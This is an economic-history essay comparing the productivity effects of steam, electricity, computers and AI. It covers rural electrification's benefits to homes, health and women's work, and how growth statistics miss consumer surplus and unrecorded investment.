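### Electricity's spillovers in the 1920s

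Without spillovers, electricity would have added only about 0.3 points a year in the 1920s, less than half of what computers added in 1974–1990. The other 0.7 points come from work by David and Wright, who related the speed-up in each manufacturing industry's TFP growth to its adoption of electric motors. Their result implies that motors added 2.4 percentage points a year to TFP growth in manufacturing. Crafts multiplied this by manufacturing's share of the economy, about 30 percent, to get 0.7. He assumed no spillovers in the rest of the economy, and none anywhere before 1919.

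The 2.4 points are nearly half of manufacturing TFP growth in that decade, which was 5.3 percent a year. If industries that bought many motors were also the ones that adopted assembly lines or hired better workers, the 2.4 points include some of the gains from those changes. If the true effect on manufacturing were 1.2 points, electricity's total in the 1920s would fall from 0.98 to about 0.6. According to Edquist and Henrekson, an earlier comparison by Paul David found that the growth of motors explained about a quarter of the differences among 15 industries in how much their productivity growth changed, so other causes could account for much of the rest.

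The estimate could also be too low. Crafts points out that economists had not seriously studied whether electricity changed how offices were organised, as it had with factories, and his figure does not include any such gain.

The totals are hard to compare because there are no spillover estimates for steam or computers. Crafts tested an extreme case for steam by crediting it with all the TFP growth in cotton, wool and iron, which added 0.22 percentage points a year to British growth between 1780 and 1860. Even then, steam's total contribution before 1860 would have been below that of computers before 1995. Spillovers from steam were probably small in this period, because inventors had developed the main textile machines for other sources of power. They may have been larger after 1850, when better engines gave factories a steadier flow of power and steamships made trade cheaper.

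A study of American industries between 1974 and 1991 found no clear effect of computer investment on users' TFP. In the late 1990s, TFP growth outside computer production rose from 0.51 to 1.13 percentage points a year. Some of that increase was probably a spillover from computers, but businesses were also using their workers and equipment more fully during a boom, which temporarily raises measured TFP.

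### Did computers pay off sooner?

Crafts considers the effect of computers to have come "quite fast" compared with steam, which took about 80 years, and electricity, which took 40. Computers were already adding 0.69 percentage points a year to growth in 1974–1990. That period began about three decades after the first electronic computers and only a few years after the microprocessor. Steam engines and railways together did not reach a comparable share of Britain's capital stock until the third quarter of the nineteenth century. In his view, Solow's remark about computers missing from the productivity statistics mostly reflected unrealistic expectations.

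Edquist and Henrekson find that the lag was no shorter for computers than for electricity. They put both at 40 to 50 years, because they count until productivity growth visibly rises. For computers, that happened in the United States in the late 1990s, about half a century after the transistor was invented in 1947. Crafts instead looks at how much computers contributed to growth, which can be a large amount even while total growth is slow.

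We can also apply his test for computers to electricity. His figures imply that electricity added about 0.35 percentage points a year to growth between 1899 and 1919, before the surge. That is half the early contribution of computers, but it began within two or three decades of the first generating stations. Computers therefore had a larger early effect, but it is much less certain that it came faster.

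How long steam took to add to growth depends on which engine is taken as the start. Edquist and Henrekson count about 140 years from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, about 85 from Watt's, and only 20 to 40 from the high-pressure engines that factories could use economically. Steam may therefore have needed a long time to become a good technology, and then added to growth about as quickly as the other technologies did.

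### What the estimates leave out

These are gross contributions, which include all the income from each technology's equipment. Alexander Field objects that without steam engines, savers would have paid for other equipment that was only slightly worse. On that view, we should remove the "more equipment" column. Steam's contribution in its best period then falls from 0.41 to 0.21 percentage points a year, and that of computers in 1974–1990 falls from 0.69 to 0.17. Electricity's contribution in the 1920s falls from 0.98 to about 0.75, nearly all of which comes from spillovers.

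On this stricter measure, computers no longer have a large early lead over steam. Crafts suggests that many economists would put the truth between the two measures. Investors could have found other projects, but probably not as many without accepting lower returns.

Differences in how prices were measured also make the comparison uncertain. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. If a new model costs the same as the old one but does twice as much, they record a large fall in price and a rise in real output. Crafts had no such prices for steam or electricity. To estimate the effect of the adjustment, he compared American figures with British ones, which did not use it. Computer prices fell 7.3 percent a year faster in the American figures for 1979–1989 and 8.8 percent faster for 1989–1994. He concluded that the adjustment added a little less than 0.1 points to the equipment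 term and about as much to the TFP term. Without it, computers would have contributed about 0.5 points a year in 1974–1990, slightly less than electricity in 1899–1929 and not far above steam at its peak.

The opposite correction, adjusting the older technologies for quality, probably matters less. Crafts already measures steam engines and electric motors by their horsepower, which captures the most important improvement. Edquist's quality-adjusted price index for Swedish electric motors fell by 4.8 percent a year relative to other producer prices in the 1920s. Measured with that index, output per worker in Sweden's electrical machinery industry grew by about 12 percent a year, while Crafts uses TFP growth of 3.5 percent for the American industry. But the American industry produced 0.8 percent of national output, so even if its TFP had grown by 12 percent a year, electricity's contribution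 to growth would have been only about 0.07 percentage points a year higher.

### Did electricity drive growth?

In Crafts' estimates, more than half of American growth in the 1920s came from other causes, and newer productivity figures also suggest that growth had many sources. *The sources of growth in a technologically progressive economy* (Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer, 2019) re-estimates American TFP for 38 industries between 1899 and 1941. It includes services such as shops and banks, which John Kendrick's older figures covered only as a remainder. It also takes better account of schooling. The share of Americans aged 14 to 17 in high school rose from 11 percent in 1900 to 68 percent by 1938, and Kendrick counted much of the resulting gain as TFP.

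In their 2017 working paper, Bakker and colleagues put TFP growth at 1.3 percent a year, compared with Kendrick's 1.7. They then tested the economist Robert Gordon's claim that a few "great inventions" had driven this growth: electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and a group of inventions in communication and entertainment. Industries based on these inventions together supplied about 38 percent of TFP growth, but only 21 percent without wholesale and retail trade, which Gordon includes because supermarkets depended on cars. Electric utilities had some of the fastest TFP growth of any industry, but trade, railways and farming contributed more to the total because they were much larger.

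These percentages exclude spillovers, which are central to the case for electricity. When Bakker and colleagues included an estimate of spillovers, their figure for the great inventions' share in the 1930s rose from 45 to 55 percent. In the working paper, they still reject the idea that spillovers were the main driver, and credit an American economy in which new methods could easily displace old ones. In the published article, they take a milder position and describe the great inventions as important but less dominant than their predecessors in the British Industrial Revolution. Crafts had found that cotton, wool, iron, canals, ships and railways supplied about 60 percent of Britain's TFP growth between 1780 and 1860.

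The new figures are consistent with a burst of growth from electrified factories in the 1920s, when manufacturing supplied about three-quarters of American TFP growth, compared with about 40 percent over the whole period. But the figures make it much harder to credit electricity with most of the growth of those four decades.

Evidence from other countries is mixed. Edquist and Henrekson cite estimates for Finland in which electrical equipment contributed 0.4 percentage points of yearly output growth in 1900–1913 and 1.2 of the 4.5 points in 1920–1938. But in Sweden, the industries that added motors fastest did not consistently have the largest gains in output per worker. Wood and cork manufacturers nearly doubled their motor capacity between 1920 and 1931, yet their output per worker grew by only 0.3 percent a year in the 1920s. Chemical manufacturers increased theirs by 42 percent, and their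 output per worker grew by 11.2 percent a year. Part of the chemical industry's gain was a recovery from a steep fall in productivity during the First World War.

The most direct challenge comes from *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?* (Ristuccia and Solomou, 2014), which compares electricity use per manufacturing worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan. For much of the period between the wars, American workers used about three times as much as European workers, and by the mid-1930s the other countries had only reached the American level of 1920. This qualifies David and Wright's finding that British factories had caught up by the end of the decade. Electricity may have been almost as widespread in British factories as in American ones, but British factories used much less of it per worker and paid about 50 percent more for it.

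The four follower countries adopted electricity along similar paths, but their productivity growth differed. Growth in output per worker sped up in Britain and Japan between the wars. In France it sped up in the 1920s and then stalled. In Germany it rose from 2.1 percent a year before 1913 to 2.8 percent in 1925–1938, a difference too small to distinguish from the usual ups and downs. Ristuccia and Solomou suggest that economic policy and the shocks of the period could explain much of the variation. Electricity may still have helped in every country, but its spread does not predict whether or when a country's productivity will surge.

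Ristuccia and Solomou also looked at 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. Electricity use grew faster than output in 79 of them, so electrification was still continuing. But across all the industries, the correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in output per worker was only 0.22, so differences in electricity use account for about 5 percent of the differences in productivity growth. The correlation with TFP growth was higher, at about 0.39, but the census did not record capital, so they had to assume that investment grew in step with electricity use.

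The test covers only five years, starting in a depression, and misses any gains from factories reorganising around motors in the 1920s. Electrifying could also have benefited each factory even if the correlation was weak. If British factories gained about 10 percent from electrifying, as Damron's cotton mills did, an industry in which a fifth of factories switched during those five years would have gained only about 2 percent.

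## When did electricity improve life at home?

Most American homes in cities and towns got electricity between 1900 and 1930, and most farms got it between 1930 and 1960. Some benefits came quickly, as farmland and rural houses rose in value and fewer rural infants died. Other benefits, including much of electricity's effect on women's paid work, took a generation or more. Smoke from coal-fired power stations offset part of the gain in health. Recent programmes in poor countries have often brought much smaller benefits, probably because many households cannot afford to use much electricity.

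### Why farms waited thirty years

In 1900, 5 percent of American homes outside farms had electricity. By 1930, 85 percent had it, compared with fewer than 10 percent of farms, according to *Short- and Long-Run Impacts of Rural Electrification* (Lewis and Severnini, 2017; final version 2020). Midsize towns got electricity after the big cities and before the farms. During the 1910s, when utilities concentrated on these towns, the share of all households with electricity rose from 15 to 35 percent, according to *Revisiting the Link Between Electrification and Fertility* (Vidart, 2024).

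Farms got electricity later than cities mainly because they were far apart. A trade publication calculated in 1925 that a mile of line could serve 50 to 200 customers in a city but only three, on average, in the country. If a mile of line cost the same in both places, each farm would have to pay at least about 17 times as much for it as a city customer. In the 1920s the National Electric Light Association, which represented the power companies, supervised the construction of lines to 359 rural families and lost $8,000 on an investment of $94,000. Few farmers could afford to generate their own power, and fewer than 4 percent owned a generator in 1930.

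Utilities also assumed that farmers would use little electricity. An experiment at Red Wing, Minnesota, from 1923 to 1928 cast doubt on this. Eight farms used 50 percent more electricity than the organisers had predicted, and 70 percent of it went on lighting, pumping water and running household appliances. But the organisers lent the families appliances and farm machines for free, so the experiment was a poor guide to what ordinary farmers would have bought.

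The federal government lowered the cost of electrification for both utilities and farmers. From 1935, the Rural Electrification Administration (REA) lent money at low interest to build rural lines and wire farms. Two other agencies, both founded in 1934, helped households borrow for wiring and appliances. By 1955, the REA had financed 1.4 million miles of line, and 95 percent of farms had electricity.

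### What electricity was worth to a farm

Lewis and Severnini studied rural electrification by measuring how far each of 2,162 rural counties was from the nearest large power station. Directly comparing farms with and without electricity would be misleading, because utilities preferred to serve richer and more crowded districts. More than 600 large stations opened between 1930 and 1960, and once a station was running, nearby farms tended to get electricity sooner. Utilities chose the sites for their fuel, cooling water and connections to cities. Rural customers used less than a tenth of the output, so utilities had little reason to build stations for them.

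Lewis and Severnini measured the early effects by comparing counties in the same state whose distance to a power station had fallen by different amounts. Americans were leaving farms in these decades, but counties that gained better access to electricity kept more of their farm population and farm jobs. Their farms also earned more. Manufacturing lost about as many jobs as farming gained, so total employment hardly changed. Pay hardly changed either. Farmland prices, house prices and rents all rose.

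Electricity can be valuable even if it doesn't raise pay. When a place becomes better to live or farm in, people bid up the price of land there. More productive farms can pay workers more, while workers will accept lower pay in exchange for a better home. If electricity improves both farms and homes, land prices rise but the effects on pay may cancel out. From the changes in land prices and pay, Lewis and Severnini estimate that a typical farm would have given up $2,400 a year (in 1990 prices), or 24 percent of its income, for electricity. About 60 percent of the total benefit came from better homes.

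Lewis and Severnini then compared this benefit with the cost of the lines, which fell from at least $13,500 a mile in the early 1930s to less than $7,200 under the Rural Electrification Administration. Three farms on a mile of line would together have valued electricity at $7,200 a year, enough to repay the lower cost in about a year. They conclude that lines were worth building even with fewer than four farms to the mile.

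The estimate of $2,400 relies on a long extrapolation. The same reduction in distance that raised farmland values by 0.45 percent raised the share of farms with electricity by only 0.34 percentage points. Lewis and Severnini divide the first figure by the second to estimate what electricity would be worth if every farm got it. If being near a power station raised land prices even slightly for some other reason, their estimate would be much too high. But their conclusion about costs would hold even if the error were large. At a quarter of the estimated benefit, three farms would still have covered the cost of a mile of line in four years, ignoring interest and repairs.

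To study the later effects, Lewis and Severnini compared counties where the distance to the nearest power station fell sharply mainly in the 1930s with counties where it did so mainly in the 1940s and 1950s. The two groups had developed in similar ways between 1910 and 1930. By 2000, about 40 years after nearly every farm had electricity, the early counties had 15 percent more people and 18 percent more jobs than the late ones. In early counties near cities, suburbs grew and displaced farms. In remote early counties, farming did better, and farm revenue per worker was 15 percent higher than in late counties. They suggest that early electricity attracted people and investment, which then attracted more.

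As with the railway towns discussed earlier, some of the people who settled in early counties would otherwise have lived in late ones, so we should not read the 15 percent as a gain for the whole country.

### Infant health and smoke from power stations

Electricity reduced deaths among rural infants. *Infant Health, Women's Fertility, and Rural Electrification in the United States, 1930–1960* (Lewis, 2018) compares rural counties that got electricity at different times and attributes 15 to 19 percent of the decline in rural infant mortality over those three decades to better access to electricity. In an earlier draft, Lewis attributed 25 to 30 percent of the decline in infant mortality to electricity in the home, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

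Running water was probably one of the main reasons. A survey of half a million farm households found that the average family without electricity used 1,400 gallons of well water a week and spent more than 10 hours collecting it. With an electric pump, parents could wash their hands, bottles and nappies more often. Refrigerators kept bacteria out of food, and families no longer had to breathe smoke from kerosene lamps.

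But much of the electricity came from burning coal, and utilities did little to reduce the pollution before the Clean Air Act of 1963. *Canary in a Coal Mine* (Clay, Lewis and Severnini, 2024) weighed the harm to infants against the benefits of electricity. It compared counties within 30 miles of a new coal-fired station with counties 30 to 90 miles away, before and after the station opened. In the 2022 version of the study, an average new station raised infant mortality in nearby counties by 0.6 deaths per 1,000 births, or about 2 percent.

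The effect of a new coal-fired power station on infant deaths depended on how many homes already had electricity. Deaths rose where most homes had it but showed no clear change where few did, which suggests that the benefits of electricity there made up for the smoke. Infant mortality fell as coal-fired capacity grew before 1950, but rose as it grew after that. By 1950, 94 percent of American homes had electricity, so another station brought as much smoke as before but connected few new families. Hydroelectric stations, which produced no smoke, were associated with lower infant mortality.

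Much of the harm was avoidable. Clay and colleagues estimate that taller chimneys, fabric filters or earlier development of hydropower would each have cost less per infant life saved than the $1 million that economists estimate Americans were willing to pay to prevent a death in 1940. The full harm to health was probably greater, because these figures exclude older children and adults.

### Did appliances reduce housework?

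Studies from the 1930s and 1940s found that a washing machine saved a rural household about nine hours a week. But the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan argued that housework did not fall sharply as families bought more appliances. In *Less Work For Mother?*, published in Invention & Technology, she pointed out that early surveys had found the average housewife doing 50 to 60 hours of unpaid work a week, and that surveys half a century later found the same. She had written in 1976 that appliances made housework less exhausting, even though they did not shorten it.

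The sociologist Joann Vanek started the debate in 1974, when she compared time diaries from the 1920s with recent ones and concluded that housework had not declined. She used published tables for the 1920s. Gershuny and Harms (2016), in *Housework now takes much less time*, went back to the original diaries, many of which had survived in the National Archives, and concluded that Vanek was wrong.

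*Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (Ramey, 2009) combines almost every time-use study since 1912. It estimates that women aged 18 to 64 did about 6 hours less housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 hours less by 2005. Men did 13 hours more a week in 2005 than in 1900. Average housework across the whole population rose slightly.

Part of the disagreement is about which women to count. Cowan described housewives, while Ramey's figures include women with jobs. The average for all women can fall when some housewives take jobs and do less housework, even if the remaining housewives work as long as before. In a group of ten women, for example, eight might be housewives who do 55 hours of housework a week and two might have jobs and do 25, for an average of 49 hours. If three of the housewives take jobs and cut their housework to 25 hours, the average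 falls to 40, although the other five still do 55.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute most of the fall that Ramey found to appliances. Two-thirds of it came after 1965, years after nearly every American home had electricity. Women doing more paid work and men doing a larger share of the chores could explain much of it.

Appliances brought benefits even though the hours spent on housework did not change. Lewis and Severnini write that families used the time they saved for other work in the home, which improved children's health. Women with washing machines, for example, did the laundry more often. A mother in 1950 might therefore have spent as many hours on housework as her own mother had in 1920, but with less heavy lifting, cleaner nappies and a healthier baby.

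### Women's schooling and paid work

In 1900 American women of working age spent about 50 hours a week on work in their own households and a little under 10 on paid work, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *Women Have Always Worked, Often in the Formal Labor Force* (2026). By 2023 they spent about equal time on each. Vidart (2024) argues in *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity* that electricity mattered more to this change through the jobs it created outside the home than through appliances that could have freed women for paid work.

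Vidart argues that electricity raised productivity and pay in skilled work that needed less physical strength, which gave girls a reason to stay in school longer. She followed individuals from one census to the next and found that employment rose more after electrification among young women with more years of required schooling, while older women did not gain. The full effect took a generation to appear because girls could choose to stay in school, while their mothers could not easily go back.

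Vidart estimates that this process explains about a quarter of the rise in women's participation in paid work between 1880 and 1940. The estimate comes from a mathematical model of how families choose schooling and work. Census records support the pattern the model predicts but don't directly measure how much of the rise the process explains. Lewis (2013), in *The short-run and long-run effects of household technological change*, describes a similar delay that begins inside the home. In his model, appliances don't necessarily lead a mother to take a job, but they lead families to invest more in their daughters' education, and the daughters later do more paid work.

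Electricity had two opposite effects on family size. Appliances made children less work to raise, while higher wages meant that women gave up more income by staying at home. American women had 3.8 children on average in 1900 and 2.3 in 1940, and Vidart attributes only 3.1 percent of this fall to electricity. Without the time saved by appliances, her estimate would be 4.3 percent. Lewis also found that rural electrification had little effect on fertility.

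### Kenya, India and Rwanda

Economists have often found much smaller benefits from recent programmes than American farms enjoyed. In rural Kenya, researchers randomly chose which communities would get subsidised connections, so that connected and unconnected households would be alike at the start. They found no economically meaningful gains soon after connection, according to Auth's summary in *Studies show rural electrification has little near-term economic impact*. India's national programme raised electricity use between 2005 and 2014 but had no major effect on economic growth.

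Auth argues that these studies ended too early, and points to the American counties that were still growing faster decades later. A study that followed rural Indian households for 17 years supports her argument. Martin Ravallion, one of its authors, reports in *Long term gains from electrification* (Economics and Poverty) that households with electricity became able to consume significantly more. The study was not an experiment, so its result depends on stronger assumptions about how connected and unconnected households differed.

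Masselus, Ankel-Peters and colleagues returned to 41 communities in rural Rwanda up to ten years after power lines arrived (*Adoption of Electricity in Rural Rwanda 10 Years after Connection*, 2025). Only 51 percent of households had a connection. Even among households within about 50 metres of a line, 18 percent had none, and this share had barely changed since 2015. The cheapest connection cost $93.

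Households that did connect used an average of only 8.1 kilowatt-hours a month, or about 97 a year, mostly for lighting and charging phones. Lewis and Severnini put average American household use at 3,854 kilowatt-hours a year, about 40 times as much. Only 23 percent of connected Rwandan households owned an appliance other than a lamp, phone or radio, and fewer than 5 percent used one to earn money. Most local businesses had a connection, but only 9 percent of tailors had an electric sewing machine.

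Purchase records from 147,000 rural Rwandan households show that electricity use in the surveyed communities peaked in the first years after connection and then declined. If households had merely needed time to learn what electricity could do, their use should have grown. The price of electricity doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle either. Cheaper electricity is of little use to a family that cannot afford a refrigerator, and when Rwanda cut its tariff by almost half, the smallest users bought only slightly more than 10 percent extra.

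A study of north-western India, cited by Masselus and colleagues, tests this explanation more directly. Electrification led to economic development in communities where the price of a local crop had jumped at about the same time, but not in communities without such a windfall. Electricity seems to have helped people who had the money and a reason to use it. In *Does Household Electrification Supercharge Economic Development?*, Lee, Miguel and Wolfram (2020) likewise conclude that connecting households is not enough and that programmes may work better if they also provide other things people need to use electricity.

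These are complementary investments, like the new buildings and machines that factories needed, and American farms had more help making them. Farm families could borrow to buy washing machines and pumps, and land values rose in the same decades that the lines arrived. In South Africa, Dinkelman (2011), in *The effects of rural electrification on employment*, found that electricity raised women's employment within five years, apparently by reducing their work at home and helping them start small businesses. However, women's wages fell, while men's earnings rose.

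The evidence therefore suggests that low incomes and a lack of appliances explain the small benefits in Rwanda better than a lack of time alone. But ten years is too short to rule out effects like those Vidart found in the United States. A Rwandan girl who was five when her village got electricity in 2013 was 14 when the researchers came back in 2022, too young to show whether electricity would change her schooling or work.

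## What do productivity and income statistics miss?

When an electric pump saved a farm family ten hours a week of carrying water, national income did not rise, because nobody had been paying for those hours. Statistics can also understate the benefit to consumers when a new product is much better than the one it replaces. Missing these benefits makes long-run growth look too slow. Statistics can miss investment too. A firm that spends a year retraining workers and reorganising production seems less productive, because statisticians do not count most of that work as output. This makes productivity growth look too slow at first and too fast later, so the error matters most when people are judging a young technology.

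### The price of light

The best-known evidence that productivity and income statistics miss consumer benefits comes from lighting. In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, Nordhaus (1996) estimated the price of light from Babylonian times onwards. He concluded that conventional indexes had overstated the growth in this price since about 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600. That is an error of 3.6 to 3.9 percent a year up to 1992.

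Conventional price indexes track the prices of candles, lamps and fuel. Nordhaus instead calculated the price of the light they give, measured in lumen-hours. A candle gives off about 13 lumens, so burning it for an hour produces about 13 lumen-hours. In the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, Tim Harford describes how Nordhaus burned 20 pounds of wood, then a little sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and measured the glow of each with a light meter. He divided the cost of the fuel by the light it produced to get a price he could compare across fires, candles, gas lamps and light bulbs.

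Measuring the price of light captures improvements that the price of fuel does not show. According to HumanProgress' *lighting costs near nothing now*, an electric bulb produced 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883, while a compact fluorescent bulb produced 68.3 in 1992. If electricity had cost the same in both years, the electricity for a given amount of light would have cost about 1/26 as much in 1992, but an index of electricity prices would have shown no change.

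Nordhaus also expressed the price in working time. To buy 1,000 lumen-hours, roughly what a bright modern bulb produces in an hour, people had to work 5.4 hours in 1800, 13 minutes in 1900 and less than half a second in 1992. Part of this fall came from higher wages, and gas and kerosene lamps had made light cheaper before electricity did. Fouquet and Pearson (2006), in *Seven centuries of energy services*, estimate that lighting in the United Kingdom cost less than one three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800.

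A price index can miss most of a fall in the price of light. Suppose a candle costs $1 and gives 100 lumen-hours, so 1,000 lumen-hours cost $10. Then a new lamp appears that gives 1,000 lumen-hours for $1 of fuel. The index tracks candles, which still cost $1, so it does not change. A year later, statisticians replace candles with lamp fuel in the index and count only changes in the fuel's price from then on. The fuel falls to 90 cents, so the index falls by 10 percent. But the price of 1,000 lumen-hours has fallen by 91 percent, from $10 to 90 cents. A household that has spent $50 a year on light throughout now gets 11 times as much light, but the official figures show its consumption rising by only 11 percent.

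Light may not be typical of other goods. Nordhaus chose it because illumination is the same service in every period, so its price can be compared over a long time. But few other things have become so much cheaper to produce. A haircut, for example, takes about as much work as it ever did. Light is also a small part of spending. A middle-class urban household spent about 4 percent of its income on it in 1800 and less than 1 percent in the 1990s, according to econlife's *the light side of economic growth* (2018). Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites an estimate that the world has spent a steady 0.72 percent of its output on light for 300 years. If light makes up 1 to 4 percent of consumption, correcting the error Nordhaus found would change the growth of total consumption by only about 0.04 to 0.15 percentage points a year. His finding matters for living standards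 as a whole only if statisticians made similar errors for many other goods.

Extra light is also worth less the more people already have. The first lamp in a dark house is worth far more than another one in a bright hallway. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that the average person in the United Kingdom used 6,500 times as much light in 2000 as in 1800, but the benefit grew by less than that.

### From running water to chatbots

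Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that national income barely reflected the large gains from the inventions of 1870 to 1970, such as electric light, running water, indoor toilets, refrigerators and cars. Henry Ford cut the price of the Model T steeply between 1910 and the early 1920s, but the American consumer price index missed these cuts because it did not include cars until 1935. National income also excludes the value of the lives of rural infants who survived because of electricity. Gordon believes that the statistics missed more in that century than they have since. If he is right, growth slowed more after 1970 than the official figures show.

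Other economists argue that statistics now miss a great deal because so many digital services are free. They try to measure the consumer surplus from these services by asking people how much money they would need to give them up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, did this for AI tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In March 2026 they asked about 2,000 American users whether they would give up all such tools for a month, offering each user one of seven amounts between $1 and $500, chosen at random. From the share who refused each amount, they estimated that the average user would need $124.50. They multiplied this by 115 million users and by 12 months to get $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in July 2025.

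This total depends heavily on a minority of users. Half of users would give up the tools for less than the median of $11.48, but about 12 percent refused even $500. Counting each of them at $500 contributes about $60 to the average, or nearly half of it. The total may be too low, because some of them may value the tools at much more than $500. It could also be too high, because the offers were hypothetical and people may refuse an imaginary $500 more readily than a real one. People also tend to ask for more money to give something up than they would pay to get it. The change between surveys is probably more reliable than the total, because most of these problems affect every survey.

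By July 2026 the estimate had reached $183 billion, according to Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?*, a web page that updates the study. The value per user had fallen slightly since March, so the increase came from new users. These figures leave out harms to users and other people.

### Can missing benefits explain a slowdown?

American labour productivity grew by 2.8 percent a year in 1995–2004 but only 1.3 percent in 2005–2015. Smartphones and social networks spread in the second period, so some economists suggested that growth had continued in forms that the statistics missed. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, replied that statistics had always missed some benefits, so mismeasurement could explain the slowdown only if they missed more growth in the second period than in the first. If they had understated growth by 1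 percentage point a year in both periods, true growth would still have fallen by 1.5 points, from 3.8 to 2.3 percent.

Syverson calculated how much unmeasured benefits would have to have grown to explain the whole productivity slowdown. If productivity had kept its earlier pace, Americans would have produced $2.7 trillion more in 2015, or $8,400 per person. New products would therefore have had to give the average person $8,400 a year in unmeasured benefits that did not exist in 2004. The largest estimate he found for the benefits of the internet was less than a third of the missing output, even with generous assumptions about the value of people's time online.

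He also looked for signs of the error elsewhere. Productivity growth slowed in dozens of countries, but the slowdown was no larger in those that made or used more digital technology. If digital industries had produced the missing output and it had gone unmeasured, their labour productivity would have had to rise by 363 percent in 11 years.

Syverson's evidence makes it unlikely that missing consumer benefits explain most of the slowdown, but they could still explain some of it. Martin and Riley (2023) review the later debate in *Productivity measurement*. They cite Martin Feldstein's argument that official figures understate growth by a large but unknown amount, and Leonard Nakamura's argument that digital products have increased the uncertainty. Martin and Riley consider the size of the effect an open question.

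Syverson's test also applies to AI. GDP has never included consumer surplus, so the relevant figure is the increase in consumer surplus from AI, which was $67 billion in the year to July 2026. That is about 0.2 percent of annual output in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. An unmeasured gain of that size would be substantial for a single product, but it is far too small to hide a transformation of the whole economy.

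### Investment that nobody records

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that national accounts also miss most of the valuable assets firms create when they adopt a general-purpose technology and invest in complementary training, software and new ways of working. Firms make many of these investments while the technology is new, so the error grows and then shrinks, as it must to explain a temporary slowdown.

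Suppose ten workers produce furniture worth $1,000,000 a year. The firm then assigns two of them to redesign production for a year, while the other eight make $800,000 worth of furniture. The following year all ten make furniture again, and the new design raises their output to $1,060,000. Their recorded equipment stays the same throughout.

| | Before | Redesign year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
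| Furniture | $1,000,000 | $800,000 | $1,060,000 |
| Unrecorded work on the new design | $0 | $200,000 | $0 |
| Measured TFP (before = 100) | 100 | 80 | 106 |
| True TFP | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the redesign year, the workers produce $800,000 of furniture and a design worth $200,000, assuming the design is worth what it cost. Statisticians count only the furniture, so measured TFP falls by 20 percent. In later years the design brings in an extra $60,000 a year, which pays back its cost in under four years. That money is a return on an asset, like the return on a new machine. But the design is not in the accounts as an asset, so statisticians attribute the extra output to TFP. Measured TFP dips below its true level and then rises above it, in a curve shaped roughly like a J.

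For the growth rate of a whole economy, the relationship is:

Measured TFP growth = true TFP growth − v × (i − k)

- *v* is the value of unrecorded investment as a share of recorded output.
- *i* is the growth rate of that investment.
- *k* is the growth rate of the stock of assets that it builds.

Unrecorded investment is output that the statistics miss, so measured productivity growth is too low when this investment grows quickly. The assets it builds up are also left out of measured inputs, which makes measured growth too high when the stock of assets grows quickly. If unrecorded investment equals 4 percent of output and grows by 20 percent a year while the stock grows by 10 percent, measured growth is 0.4 percentage points too low. If investment growth later slows to 2 percent while the stock grows by 7 percent, measured growth is 0.2 points too high. The error disappears once both grow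 at the same rate, even if firms still invest a great deal.

*v* is hard to estimate because nobody records the investment. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer it from share prices. In their 2018 working paper, each extra dollar of recorded research and development was associated with an extra $1.85 to $2.98 in a firm's market value. They attribute the amount above one dollar to unrecorded assets and the cost of adjusting to new investment. But investors may also pay more for a firm because it has little competition, or because they are too optimistic about its technology. The method could then count monopoly profits or a stock market bubble as useful investment.

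In the 2021 article, they estimate that counting the unrecorded investment that went with computer hardware and software would raise American TFP at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent. This explains little of the slowdown after 2004. In a revised version of the working paper, the correction was already 11.3 percent at the end of 2004, so it raised growth over the next 13 years by only about 0.3 percentage points a year. That is about a fifth of the 1.5-point fall in labour productivity growth, and the correction explains even less of the fall because it also raised growth before 2004.

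In their 2018 paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson also asked whether investment in AI could already be hiding growth. American output growth had slowed by 0.55 percentage points a year, equivalent to $107 billion in 2017. Firms had spent $26–39 billion on AI in 2016, so to account for the slowdown, they would have needed to make $2.70 to $4.10 of unrecorded investment for each recorded dollar. The economists considered that possible for 2017 but unlikely for earlier years, when firms had spent much less on AI. In the revised version, they describe the effect of AI as small but growing.

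### Do firms that adopt AI follow a J-curve?

The J-curve is easy to invoke because low productivity early on is consistent with both a technology that will raise productivity later and one that never will. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) found that American banks' relative profitability had been falling before they first mentioned generative AI in their financial filings, and jumped in the quarter when they did. The study interprets the fall as the cost of preparing for AI. But banks that were doing badly may have turned to AI in the hope of recovering, and the timing of the fall fits both explanations.

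Large companies' results are similarly ambiguous. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) found that firms with deeper AI adoption did not consistently earn more revenue per employee between 2016 and 2025. The gains may not have arrived yet, or less productive firms may have been keener to adopt AI. *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) warns against assuming that weak early performance will always be followed by gains. It adds that a firm can grow after adopting AI by taking customers from competitors, which would not make the whole economy more productive.

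The most detailed test comes from American factories. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to survey factories about their use of AI in 2021, before generative AI spread. About 23 percent used some form of AI, such as machine vision for checking quality. Among factories with similar equipment, management and other technology, those that scored one standard deviation higher on an index of AI use, built from the survey answers, had 1.3 percent lower total factor productivity (TFP).

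That comparison could mislead if factories that used AI differed in some other way. McElheran and colleagues therefore compared factories whose managers reported a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with factories whose managers did not. Factories without this barrier used more AI. The economists assume that the barrier affected productivity only by changing AI use, which is a strong assumption because managers who know about AI may run their factories differently in other ways. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use reduced TFP by about 44 percent. This estimate applies only to factories whose decision to use AI depended on having the expertise, about 3 percent of the sample, and many of those had relatively little digital information for AI to learn from. An earlier version of the study described the results as "causal evidence" of a J-curve, while the later draft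 treats this estimate as one part of a "collage of evidence".

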